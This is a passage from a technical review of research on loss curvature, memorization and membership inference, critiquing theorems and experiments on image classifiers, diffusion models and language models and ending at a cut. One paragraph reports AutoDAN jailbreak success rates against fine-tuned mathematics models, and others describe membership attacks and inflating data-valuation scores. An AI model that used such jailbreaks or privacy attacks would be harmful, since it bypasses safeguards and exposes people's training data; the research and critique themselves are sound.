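Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, compute the same vectors but average ‖Hv‖² instead of vᵀHv. The result is tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which, unlike the trace, measures the amount of curvature regardless of its sign. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, define input loss curvature as the sum of the absolute eigenvalues and equate this with the trace, but the two are equal only when no eigenvalue is negative. For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and −3, their absolute values sum to 6 but the trace is zero.

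Their theorems are about tr(H), but in their experiments they measure tr(H²) and treat it as proportional to tr(H). The two aren't proportional. Four eigenvalues of 1 and a single eigenvalue of 4 both give tr(H) = 4, but tr(H²) is 4 in the first case and 16 in the second.

### Why rare and mislabelled examples score high

The earlier logistic classifier shows part of the reason, which is that curvature is high where the model is unsure. If p is the probability of the correct label and w the vector of weights, the Hessian is p(1 − p)·wwᵀ and its trace is p(1 − p)‖w‖². For the weights in that example, the trace is 0.31 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0.012 when p is 0.99.

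In a deep network, loss curvature also depends on the shape of the boundary between classes. A typical image lies among many similar images with the same label, so the model soon becomes confident about the whole neighbourhood and the loss there is flat. A rare image has few such neighbours, and a mislabelled one lies among images with a different label. To fit either, the model has to bend the boundary around that image, so the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

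This difference becomes harder to see late in training. On CIFAR-100, Garg and colleagues found that the average curvature at the training images rose until the network began to overfit, at about epoch 20, and then fell. Once the model predicts the training labels correctly, minimizing cross-entropy continues to increase its confidence, which flattens the loss around memorized images too. Garg and colleagues therefore average each image's curvature over all epochs.

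Many of the images with the highest curvature scores were errors in the datasets. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 45 of the 100 highest-scoring ImageNet images belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, as did 36 of the top 60 on CIFAR-100, where the same picture might be labeled both "girl" and "baby". They also changed 1% of the labels at random and used curvature to find the changed ones. The AUC was above 0.99 on MNIST, 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a method based on how soon a network forgets an example did better, at 0.95, and combining the two gave 0.96.

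### The match with memorization scores

Garg and colleagues compared their curvature scores with Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. They reported that their method needed about three orders of magnitude less computation. They seem to be counting training runs, since measuring curvature at every epoch also multiplies the work within the run by roughly the number of random vectors.

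Unlike a correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages, so it can be high for two unrelated sets of positive numbers. For two independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.75. Memorization scores cluster near zero, which lowers this baseline, but without knowing the baseline one can't tell how much of the 0.72 reflects a real association. The similarity rose to 0.90 on the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images, but restricting the comparison to images with similar memorization scores can raise it even if curvature doesn't rank those images more accurately.

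An older curvature score, which used one adversarial direction at the end of training, had a similarity of only 0.17 on CIFAR-100. The new method changed both the direction and the timing, but the match for single epochs also dropped late in training, so averaging over epochs explains at least part of the improvement. Pollock and colleagues similarly found that the course of the loss during training is a much better indicator of which records are exposed than gradients and losses on the finished model.

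Curvature may not be needed to estimate memorization. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a newer proxy, cumulative sample loss, which is an example's loss averaged over the training epochs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the training iteration after which the model always classifies an example correctly. It checked its proxies against memorization scores for 150 CIFAR-100 images and found indirect support for this one, which closely followed Feldman and Zhang's estimates. Both quantities can be recorded during ordinary training without computing extra gradients.

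Ravikumar and colleagues tested the link differently, by averaging end-of-training curvature over 1,000 CIFAR-100 models and 100 ImageNet models. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a straight line, except at the extremes. But the highest curvature in a bin doesn't show how well curvature predicts the memorization score of a typical image, and it tends to be larger in bins with more images. The method also loses curvature's computational advantage over memorization scores, because it requires about as many models.

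### Two theorems and their additive terms

Ravikumar and colleagues proved two bounds that involve curvature. Let m be the number of training examples and L the largest possible loss. The first theorem states that, with high probability,

|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) · E[ tr(Hᵢ) ] + c₁

c₁ = ρE‖α‖³/(6L) + mβ/L + (4m − 1)γ/L + 2(m − 1)Δ/L

Here Hᵢ is the input Hessian at example i for a model trained without that example. The other symbols describe the training method and the data:

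- β limits how much the average loss changes when one example is left out.
- γ limits the gap between the loss on the training set and the loss on new data.
- Δ limits how far the model's average loss is from that of the true function.
- ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes, and α is the displacement from example i to a neighbouring training example.

The second theorem bounds the average curvature for training that is differentially private with parameter ε:

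E[ tr(H) ] ≤ L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) + c₂

c₂ = (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ + ρE‖α‖³/6

A memorization score can't exceed 1, so the first bound is informative only if its right side is below 1. Three terms of c₁ contain a factor of about m, so they grow with the dataset unless β, γ and Δ shrink at least as fast as 1/m. Nothing makes Δ shrink, and part of γ shrinks only as 1/√m. The proof also requires γ to be at least 2L/m, which makes the third term at least 8 − 2/m. The bound is therefore always at least about 8, even if the curvature is zero. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a suitable distribution of displacements removes the ρ term, but that term contains the average cube of the displacement's length, which is zero only if every displacement is zero.

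The second bound has the same problem. With CIFAR's 50,000 training images and ε = 1, its first term alone is 50,001 × 0.632 × L, or more than 31,000 times the maximum loss. Without privacy, the term would be 50,001 times the maximum loss, so even strong privacy lowers it by only 37%.

Ravikumar and colleagues tested the second theorem by training private models with values of ε from 5 to 100, and found that a curve based on the theorem fitted the measured curvature closely. The fit shows that curvature and loss change together as the privacy setting changes, but it hardly tests the predicted effect of ε, because 1 − e^(−ε) changes by less than 0.7% over that range. The shape of the curve comes almost entirely from L, which they replaced with a function of ε fitted to the models' final losses.

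So the theorems don't establish that low curvature prevents memorization or that privacy lowers curvature to any useful level. The third theorem, which limits the memorization score to 1 − e^(−ε) under differential privacy, is sound but doesn't involve curvature. The measurements, which don't depend on the theorems, show that unusual and mislabelled images tend to have high curvature during training, and that images with high memorization scores often do too. This makes curvature useful for deciding which examples to inspect, but a low curvature score guarantees nothing about an example.

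### A membership attack that uses curvature

Garg and colleagues noticed that curvature at validation images keeps rising throughout training, while curvature at training images eventually falls. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024) used this difference to build a membership inference attack. It works like LiRA, except that the attacker fits the two normal distributions to the curvature at the record instead of the model's confidence in the record's label.

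An attacker who sees only the outputs can't compute gradients, so the attack estimates curvature from the loss at four nearby points. With two random ±1 vectors u and v,

uᵀHv ≈ [ L(x + hu + hv) − L(x + hu − hv) − L(x − hu + hv) + L(x − hu − hv) ] / 4h²

Multiplying this by uᵀv and averaging over many draws gives the trace, because the terms from the Hessian's off-diagonal entries average to zero. Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy used ten draws, or 40 queries, with h = 0.001. The method needs very precise outputs. In the logistic example, the four losses typically combine to a value of less than one millionth, so rounding the service's probabilities to four decimal places would probably make the estimate unusable.

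The table compares two versions of the attack with LiRA and with the best of five other attacks in each column. The attacks that need reference models used 64 for the CIFAR datasets and 52 for ImageNet. The last column gives the true-positive rate on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | AUC, ImageNet | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, log-likelihood version | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.688 | 8.3% |
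| Curvature, likelihood-ratio version | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 23.9% |
| LiRA | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.617 | 15.8% |
| Best other attack | 0.765 | 0.909 | 0.673 | 10.5% |

The log-likelihood version had the highest AUC on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it was much worse than LiRA at the low false-positive rate that matters most. The likelihood-ratio version was better than LiRA there but had a lower AUC than LiRA on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The gap between the two versions is puzzling because the paper defines one score as the negative logarithm of the other, so they should rank records identically. The code must differ from these definitions in some way, which makes the results harder to interpret.

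The attack also did well when the target and reference models had different architectures. With ResNet-18 reference models and a VGG-11 target with batch normalization, the likelihood-ratio version identified 22.8% of CIFAR-100 members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 3.2% for LiRA. Some of this advantage may come from making more queries than LiRA. Each attack examined every image and its mirror image, but LiRA needs only one query for each.

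Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy explain the advantage by comparing two upper bounds on how much a record's presence can shift a score's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound is ε for the model's confidence and grows with m² for curvature, so they conclude that curvature must outperform confidence on large enough datasets if both bounds are tight. But the curvature bound can't be tight once it exceeds ε, because curvature is calculated from the trained model and differential privacy limits the divergence of anything calculated from that model to the same ε. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the log-likelihood version began to outperform the older attacks at about 5,000 images in their experiments on random subsets of CIFAR-100.

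No independent group appears to have published a direct comparison with LiRA since then. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call curvature one of the strongest membership signals, but they cite earlier work for this, and one of them also worked on the 2024 theorems. Other research has moved towards attacks that use the model's weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, show that the best possible attack on models trained with stochastic gradient descent needs the weights as well as the outputs. Their own attack uses the inverse Hessian with respect to the weights, much as leverage scores do.

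### Diffusion models

Sule and colleagues tested curvature on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and sometimes reproduce training images. They trained six models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and two on photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorized if it was much closer to one training image than to any other.

Average curvature at the training images rose along with the share of memorized outputs but started rising earlier. The gap in curvature between training and validation images was a clearer signal. On the face data, this gap appeared just as memorization began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the validation loss kept falling, so it gave no sign of memorization. The curvature gap there peaked only when most of the models were already memorizing, so stopping at the peak would have been too late. Unlike in the classifiers, curvature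 at the training images didn't fall late in training, probably because a diffusion model's squared-error loss doesn't flatten the way a classifier's loss does as the classifier becomes more confident.

Once memorization was heavy, the face model reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, but an image's curvature did not predict how often. In these models, Sule and colleagues found that curvature is a proxy for memorization in the model as a whole but does not show which images are at greatest risk.

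### Manipulating the scores

Memorization scores can also help set the price of data, since highly memorized examples tend to influence a model strongly. This gives sellers a reason to inflate the scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes an easy way to do this. The seller treats an image as a matrix, computes its pseudoinverse, rescales the result to the normal range of pixel values and keeps the original label. The seller doesn't need to know which model or scoring method the buyer uses.

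When the seller altered ten images in a CIFAR-10 training set, their average memorization score on a VGG-11 network rose by 0.43, from a normal level of 0.23. On MNIST, it rose by 0.62, from 0.01. The increases shrank to 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on MNIST when the seller altered 1,000 images, presumably because the altered images were then less unusual. The curvature proxy was also vulnerable. Altering ten CIFAR-10 images raised it by 0.25 on a ResNet-18, from 0.09. Moving images just across the decision boundary of an existing model had almost no effect on any of the scores.

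The altered images look like noise, so a person would notice them, but Do and colleagues argue that nobody can inspect large datasets by hand. The memorization score is correct in one sense, because the model does depend on each altered image to predict its label, but that dependence doesn't make the image valuable. The altered images could also mislead a privacy auditor who examines only the highest-scoring records, since someone who contributes a few hundred of them could push the records of real people off the list.

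### Memorized text in a language model's weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied curvature with respect to a language model's weights, averaged over a large sample of text. They found memorized content mainly in the flat directions, which seems to contradict the idea that memorized examples are sharp.

The two findings are compatible because each memorized example is sharp in its own direction. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 examples. Each one's loss has a curvature of 100 along a private direction, which affects no other example, and a curvature of 1 along a direction that all of them share. Averaged over all the examples, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has only 100/1,000, or 0.1, a tenth as much. Merullo and colleagues describe the private directions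 as largely cancelling out, but the curvature they measure is never negative, so averaging dilutes it rather than cancelling it.

Some of the evidence cited for the sharpness of single examples, including the work of Garg and colleagues, concerns the curvature of the loss in the input rather than the weights. Inferring weight curvature from input curvature is plausible for a single example, because within a layer a small change in the features has the same effect as some small change in the weights.

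To test the idea, Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, into components ordered by average curvature. They kept the highest-curvature components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The share of memorized training passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After an earlier method, which has to train on examples of the text to be forgotten, the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

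The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on questions that required remembered facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one school problem, the edited model produced word-for-word the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on the names of company chief executives but barely changed on the largest cities of countries. Deleting the flat directions to protect privacy would therefore also remove knowledge that users want.

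## Whether sharper models leak more about their training data

Curvature can help find memorized examples within one model, but a sharper model doesn't necessarily leak more. Two studies that compared whole models reached opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that image classifiers that needed less training data were sharper and leaked more. Kim and colleagues found that training a classifier to be flatter makes it leak more. Both sets of measurements can be correct, because Liu and colleagues changed the training data and starting weights, while Kim and colleagues changed the training algorithm.

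### Eight pairs of models with matching accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained eight pairs of classifiers, choosing the size of each training set so that both models in a pair had nearly the same accuracy on training and test images. In four pairs, one model trained on a small set of images rated high by KNN-Shapley, a data-valuation method, and the other on a larger set rated low. In the remaining pairs, one model started from weights trained on ImageNet and needed fewer new images than the other, which started from random weights. Two pairs were Swin transformers and the rest ResNet-18s.

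Each cell gives the value for the model with more training images first. The true-positive rate is measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for a simple attack that sets a threshold on a score combining the correct label's probability with the model's overall uncertainty. The last column gives the average number of PGD steps, out of 40, at which the model still classified the image correctly.

| Pair | Training images | Sharpness | True-positive rate | PGD steps |
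|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low or high ratings | 5,000 / 1,180 | 0.041 / 0.059 | 0.11% / 0.16% | 3.85 / 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 with Swin, low or high ratings | 5,000 / 700 | 0.017 / 0.019 | 0.09% / 0.30% | 0.70 / 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, low or high ratings | 50,000 / 12,000 | 0.055 / 0.060 | 0.10% / 0.27% | 20.89 / 10.46 |
| PubFig83 (faces), low or high ratings | 4,000 / 1,950 | 0.123 / 0.148 | 0.32% / 1.51% | 2.34 / 1.30 |
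| CIFAR-10, random or ImageNet weights | 4,000 / 1,850 | 0.031 / 0.133 | 0.05% / 0.21% | 3.58 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 with Swin, random or ImageNet weights | 28,000 / 180 | 0.001 / 0.037 | 0.11% / 0.54% | 3.22 / 0.11 |
| TinyImageNet, random or ImageNet weights | 20,000 / 4,700 | 0.051 / 0.120 | 0.14% / 0.67% | 14.03 / 3.64 |
| PubFig83, random or ImageNet weights | 3,680 / 2,800 | 0.135 / 0.255 | 0.01% / 0.37% | 1.83 / 0.41 |

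In all eight pairs, the model with fewer training images was sharper, leaked more and withstood fewer PGD steps. But guessing would identify 0.1% of members at this false-positive rate, and the attack identified 0.11% or less for six of the 16 models. Some of the higher rates reflect only a few images. The Swin model that started from ImageNet weights trained on 180 new images, so its rate of 0.54% corresponds to a single image.

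The large gap between the PubFig83 models is also less reliable than it looks. PubFig83 has 830 test images, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% doesn't allow even one false positive, and the result depends on the single test image that most resembles a training image. Models trained on the 1,950, 3,000 and 5,000 highest-rated faces had true-positive rates of 1.51%, 0.12% and 1.90%, which suggests that chance plays a large part. The TinyImageNet results are more reliable because the 0.67% there is about 31 of the model's 4,700 training images.

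The PGD scores also need caution, because they probably come from images that the models mostly classify correctly, perhaps training images. An image that the model misclassifies before the attack should score about zero, so a model with 36% test accuracy could average at most about 14 of the 40 steps over all the test images. One such TinyImageNet model averaged 20.89. A model trained on all of TinyImageNet averaged 36.93 steps without any defence, even though the attack could change each pixel by 8/255. At that limit, Walter and colleagues needed only ten PGD steps to reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy. Very confident predictions may have stalled the attack through gradient masking, in which case the scores partly measure confidence.

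Sharpness is much less useful for comparing models from different pairs. The Swin model trained on low-rated CIFAR-10 images was flatter than the corresponding ResNet (0.017 compared with 0.041), yet it withstood only 0.70 PGD steps, compared with 3.85 for the ResNet. Among the eight models with larger training sets, the PubFig83 model that started from random weights was the sharpest but leaked the least. Over all 16 models, sharpness has a rank correlation of 0.41 with the true-positive rate and −0.04 with the number of PGD steps.

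Liu and colleagues also tested model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to train a copy. The sharper model was not always more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, copies that started from random weights reached 62.6% accuracy when they imitated the flatter model, which was trained from random weights, but only 58.1% when they imitated the sharper model, which was based on ImageNet weights. When the copies also started from the public ImageNet weights, they reached 65.2% with the flatter model and 67.3% with the sharper one. The other three pairs of this kind showed the same reversal.

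### Smaller training sets and lower learning rates

A smaller training set should by itself increase leakage. In the eight pairs, the less leaky model had between 1.3 and 156 times as many training images as the leakier one. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) derives a power law relating the success of strong membership attacks to the number of examples per class, and confirms it on fine-tuned image classifiers. In linear regression, average leverage is inversely proportional to the number of records, so cutting the records from 5,000 to 1,180 would make the model depend on each one about four times as much.

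Further results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models trained on different numbers of the highest-rated CIFAR-10 images and on all the images.

| Training images | Test accuracy | Sharpness | True-positive rate | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,180 | 48.0% | 0.059 | 0.16% | 1.33 |
| 20,000 | 88.5% | 0.031 | 0.07% | 10.03 |
| 40,000 | 93.4% | 0.027 | 0.04% | 17.60 |
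| 49,000 (all) | 94.8% | 0.025 | 0.01% | 18.60 |

As the training set grows, the model becomes flatter, leaks less and withstands more PGD steps. Sharpness could therefore be a side effect of having few training images, with no influence of its own on leakage. Accuracy also rises with training set size, so these models don't isolate the effect of size. On PubFig83, by contrast, the model trained on all 6,970 faces was sharper than the one trained on the 3,000 highest-rated faces (0.155 compared with 0.130), but it withstood more PGD steps (3.32 compared with 1.27), and the attack identified none of its members.

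The learning rate probably also affects sharpness in the pairs that compare random with ImageNet weights. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, explain that in a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1 and the steps overshoot by more each time. Earlier research found that the largest curvature in neural networks tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η. That limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a rate of 0.01.

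Liu and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for ResNets with random weights and 0.01 for those with ImageNet weights. The Swin models had the same tenfold difference. The exact limit differs for training with small batches and momentum, but a lower rate still allows sharper solutions. In these four pairs, one model was 1.9 to 37 times as sharp as the other. In the pairs that compared low-rated with high-rated images, where both models used the same learning rate, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.4.

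### Mixed results for language models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three mathematics models on film reviews. The models' sharpness varied widely, from 0.06 for Instruct to 0.56 for PRIME and 0.91 for SimpleRL. PRIME and SimpleRL, which lost more from the fine-tuning, had been trained with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

All three models solved at least 98% of a set of ordinary mathematics problems. On versions altered to mislead them, Instruct solved 89.3%, SimpleRL 82.0% and PRIME 82.3%. AutoDAN, a jailbreak that repeatedly recombines and mutates a set of prompts, succeeded on 91.9% of harmful requests for Instruct, 100% for SimpleRL and 99.0% for PRIME. It needed an average of 4.32 rounds for Instruct but only about half a round for the others, so one of the starting prompts usually worked. The simplest explanation is that SimpleRL and PRIME had received little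 or no training to refuse harmful requests, so their sharpness on mathematics problems may have nothing to do with the jailbreak's success.

Which model appeared to leak more about membership depended on the attack. An attack using the probability that the model gave to a problem's reference solution identified more members for the flatter Instruct model at low false-positive rates. Another, using the model's confidence in its own generated solution, identified more members for the reinforcement-learning model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first attack misses some of the reinforcement-learning model's leakage because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without requiring the model to reproduce the reference text.

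A third attack, Min-k%, averages the log probabilities of the least likely 15% of a solution's tokens. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, its true-positive rate was 0.89% for Instruct and 1.77% for SimpleRL, or three and six of the 339 presumed members. The AUC is firmer evidence because it uses all 678 problems, half of them presumed non-members, but the difference was small, at 0.823 compared with 0.857. The labels are also uncertain, since Liu and colleagues had no record of what the models trained on and inferred membership from the part of the MATH dataset that each problem came from.

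They found similar differences between two 32-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on film reviews lowered Instruct's mathematics score by 3.3 points and SimpleRL's by 14.4, and Min-k% identified two members for Instruct and six for SimpleRL. They don't report sharpness for the larger models, so these results support a difference between training methods but don't test sharpness as a proxy.

### Flatter models that leak more

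Kim and colleagues kept the training data and architecture the same and compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with SAM. They also designed an algorithm called Sharp to find sharp minima. It minimizes

L(θ) − β · max { L(θ + δ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ }

and so favours weights that have a low loss themselves but a high loss nearby. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. The attack calls an image a member if the model's highest probability for any label exceeds a threshold, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

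| Training | Trace of the Hessian | Accuracy of the confidence attack | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1,557 | 59.7% | 76.1% |
| SGD | 308 | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| SAM | 84 | 79.1% | 81.6% |

Flatter models leaked more on CIFAR-100, the only dataset for which Kim and colleagues report the Hessian trace. Sharp also leaked least and SAM most on CIFAR-10, shopping records (Purchase-100) and hospital records (Texas-100). On eye photographs from a diabetes screening dataset, SAM raised the attack's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.1%.

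They then ran LiRA, training 256 models on random halves of each dataset and attacking ten of them. They again measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | AUC, SGD | AUC, SAM | True-positive rate, SGD | True-positive rate, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.730 | 0.764 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 | 0.689 | 0.702 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
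| Texas-100 | 0.808 | 0.816 | 6.9% | 8.2% |

SAM increased the true-positive rate by 14% to 42% in relative terms. RMIA, an attack that compares each record with many others from the same source, gave the same result except on Texas-100, where the true-positive rate was slightly lower with SAM. This is stronger evidence than the paired comparison of Liu and colleagues, because the training sets were the same size and the attacks identified far more members.

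SAM improves accuracy on new data but also leaks more, and Kim and colleagues attribute both effects to rare kinds of example. On CIFAR-100, SAM gave fewer images a memorization score near zero and more images a mid-range score than SGD did. The tiger images that SAM memorized more than SGD did included close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers. These are unusual but correctly labelled, so learning them helps the model recognize similar test images. SAM's advantage was largest for test images whose predictions depended on a few training examples. For typical images, SGD was very slightly better. However, the researchers took the SGD memorization scores from earlier published work, so differences in the training recipes may explain part of the contrast.

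### Why members might stand out in a flatter model

Kim and colleagues offer a theory based on linear models with more weights than training records, where many choices of weights θ fit every label exactly. Under standard assumptions, SGD finds the one with the smallest ‖θ‖². To represent SAM, they instead choose the exact fit that minimizes

‖θ‖² + η · θᵀΣθ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and η now sets the strength of the penalty. For the squared-error loss, Σ is also the Hessian, so the penalty falls most heavily on weights along sharply curved directions.

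If inputs average zero, the model's output θᵀx on a new record x from the same source has variance θᵀΣθ, so the penalty is η times the variance of the output on unseen data. The penalized solution can't have a higher variance than SGD's, because SGD's solution already has the smallest ‖θ‖² and would then be better on both terms. For members, the output equals the label under either algorithm. An attacker who flags every record with a large output as a member therefore identifies the same members but wrongly flags fewer non-members.

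For example, suppose that the only training record has inputs (1, 1) and label 10, and that the two inputs have variances of 4 and 1. The smallest weights that fit the record are (5, 5). With η = 1, the penalized solution is about (2.9, 7.1), which gives less weight to the more variable input. This reduces the standard deviation of the output on new records from 11.2 to 9.1. If the attacker classifies every record whose output has an absolute value of at least 10 as a member, the share of non-members misclassified falls from 37% to 27%.

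The theorem describes a penalty that resembles SAM's, but it doesn't compare a flat minimum with a sharp one. With the squared-error loss, the Hessian of a linear model is the same for every θ, so all the solutions the theorem compares are equally sharp, whether sharpness is measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

The extension to LiRA has a different problem. It assumes that the model's output for a record varies more between training runs when the record is in the training set. Dodd and colleagues measured these variances in image classifiers and found that the output usually varies less when the record is included. If the theory's other assumptions hold, reducing the variance for non-members would then weaken the attack.

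A formula that Dodd and colleagues derived for a simpler kind of model, Gaussian process regression, suggests when the conclusion might still hold. LiRA's score for a record with label y is

Λ = ½ ln(σ²_out/σ²_in) + (y − μ_out)²/(2σ²_out) − (y − μ_in)²/(2σ²_in)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the prediction with the record in the training set (in) or left out (out). Reducing σ_out lowers the first term but raises the second. The net effect is to raise the score if the label is more than one σ_out from μ_out, meaning that models trained without the record predict it badly. Lower variance would then expose unusual records more while making ordinary ones harder to detect. That fits the higher true-positive rates for SAM, but Kim and colleagues don't report the variances needed to check it.

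### Possible reconciliations

The sharpness values that Liu and colleagues report reflect both the gradient on test images and the curvature, whereas the Hessian trace that Kim and colleagues used measures only curvature. The two measures could therefore rank the same models differently. For example, a confident mistake on a test image produces a large gradient but little curvature, so an overconfident model could look sharp by the first measure and flat by the second. Neither paper reports both measures, so their data can't show whether this happened.

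There is better evidence that the two interventions increased leakage in different ways. If Kim and colleagues' explanation applied to all eight pairs, the leakier model in each pair should be less overconfident on unseen images. But when Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images, the leakier model had the larger gap in seven pairs. The exception was TinyImageNet with ImageNet weights, where the gap was 0.25 for the leakier model and 0.32 for the other. For that pair, Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Kim and colleagues, that general overconfidence had hidden the difference between members and non-members. In the other pairs, the smaller training sets are a more likely cause of the greater leakage.

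How well a model fits its training data also matters, particularly for the Sharp algorithm. An attacker who accuses every record that the model classifies correctly is right with probability

½ (1 + training accuracy − test accuracy)

If Sharp had learned all its CIFAR-100 training images, this simple attack would be right 61.9% of the time. The best of Kim and colleagues' four attacks reached only 59.7%, even though some of them use the correct label. Sharp therefore probably failed to learn some of its training images, and a model reveals little about an image it hasn't learned. Kim and colleagues don't report training accuracy, so readers can't check this directly. Sharp's training accuracy matters because the gap between Sharp and SGD accounts for 17.5 of the 19.4 percentage points between Sharp and SAM. This objection doesn't apply to the LiRA comparison, which doesn't involve Sharp.

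Every model in Liu and colleagues' eight pairs was at least 99.9% accurate on its training images, so a poor fit can't explain their results. Their pairs show that a sharper model can leak more when it also has fewer training images. The LiRA results are more relevant for deciding whether to reduce sharpness to protect privacy, because they show that a flatter model can leak more when the data stay the same. They suggest that SAM would increase leakage.

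Differentially private training, which guarantees a limit on leakage, can make a model either flatter or sharper. Hussain and Fang trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without privacy, using values of ε from 16 to 64. Private training usually gave flatter solutions, especially at low learning rates. At high learning rates with weak privacy, however, sharpness approached the usual limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and sometimes exceeded it. Earlier studies had reported that private training gives sharper solutions. Hussain and Fang suggest that privacy slowed training in their experiments and that sharpness might have risen later.

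### Estimating leakage from losses alone

The loss statistic of Dodd and colleagues is an alternative to sharpness for comparing how much whole models leak, and it needs neither gradients nor reference models. Unlike sharpness, it does not change when a network's layers are rescaled without changing the network's function, because every loss stays the same.

The method starts from the fact that training and test images come from the same source. Without training, about the same share of each group would have a high loss. Dodd and colleagues set a threshold that only a small share β of training images exceed, usually 0.1%. If 20% of test images exceed it, then about 20% of training images would also have done so had the model not trained on them, and training has moved 19.9% below the threshold. These are mostly the images that LiRA can identify. If T is the share of test images above the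 threshold and κ the fraction of the moved images that LiRA finds, then

LiRA's true-positive rate ≈ κ · (T − β)

The theory doesn't require κ to be the same for every model, but κ was roughly constant across the 37 image classifiers tested. The table compares T with other predictors of LiRA's true-positive rate on those classifiers. The error is root-mean-square, in percentage points.

| Predictor | R² | Error |
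|---|---|---|
| Share of test images above the threshold | 0.944 | 3.6 |
| RMIA with two reference models | 0.909 | 4.6 |
| AUC of the loss-threshold attack | 0.802 | 6.8 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.681 | 8.6 |

When Dodd and colleagues predicted results for an architecture left out of the fit, the error rose only to 3.8 points, but it rose to 6.4 points for a left-out dataset. Within each dataset, the rank correlation was between 0.92 and 0.95, so the statistic is better at ranking models trained on the same data than at predicting their exact leakage.

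T works less well for language models, where the losses of members and non-members have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a small shift. Large text collections also contain near-duplicates, so leaving out one record changes little. For these models, Dodd and colleagues instead use the AUC of the loss-threshold attack as the predictor. Its error was 1.8 points for LiRA on five GPT-2 models with 10 million to one billion parameters, and its R² was 0.862 for RMIA on eight Pythia models. To choose between T and the AUC, they check how far the non-member losses depart from a shifted bell curve fitted to the member losses. On 83 models, including some with a privacy defence, this rule gave an error of 6.0 points, compared with 7.4 for always using T and 7.8 for always using the AUC.

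None of these studies tests the loss statistic and sharpness on the same models, and Dodd and colleagues didn't test models trained with SAM. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's true-positive rate differs by 3.7 percentage points between SGD and SAM, which is about the statistic's typical error. The statistic might still rank the two correctly, since they share an architecture and a dataset. The accuracy gap would probably rank them incorrectly, because SAM had higher test accuracy but leaked more.

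The statistic also casts doubt on how much the attacks used by Liu and colleagues could detect. In their first CIFAR-10 pair, both models classified almost every training image correctly but misclassified about half the test images. About half the test images would therefore have a higher loss than nearly all the training images, which suggests that both models would be highly vulnerable to LiRA. However, the simple attack identified only 0.11% and 0.16% of members. Liu and colleagues didn't run LiRA, so it is unknown whether the sharper model in each pair would also leak more under a strong attack.

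## Gradient size and the reconstruction of data in federated learning

In federated learning, participants send out gradients computed from their data, and an attacker may be able to recover training records from these gradients. Membership inference, by contrast, reveals at most whether a record was in the training set.

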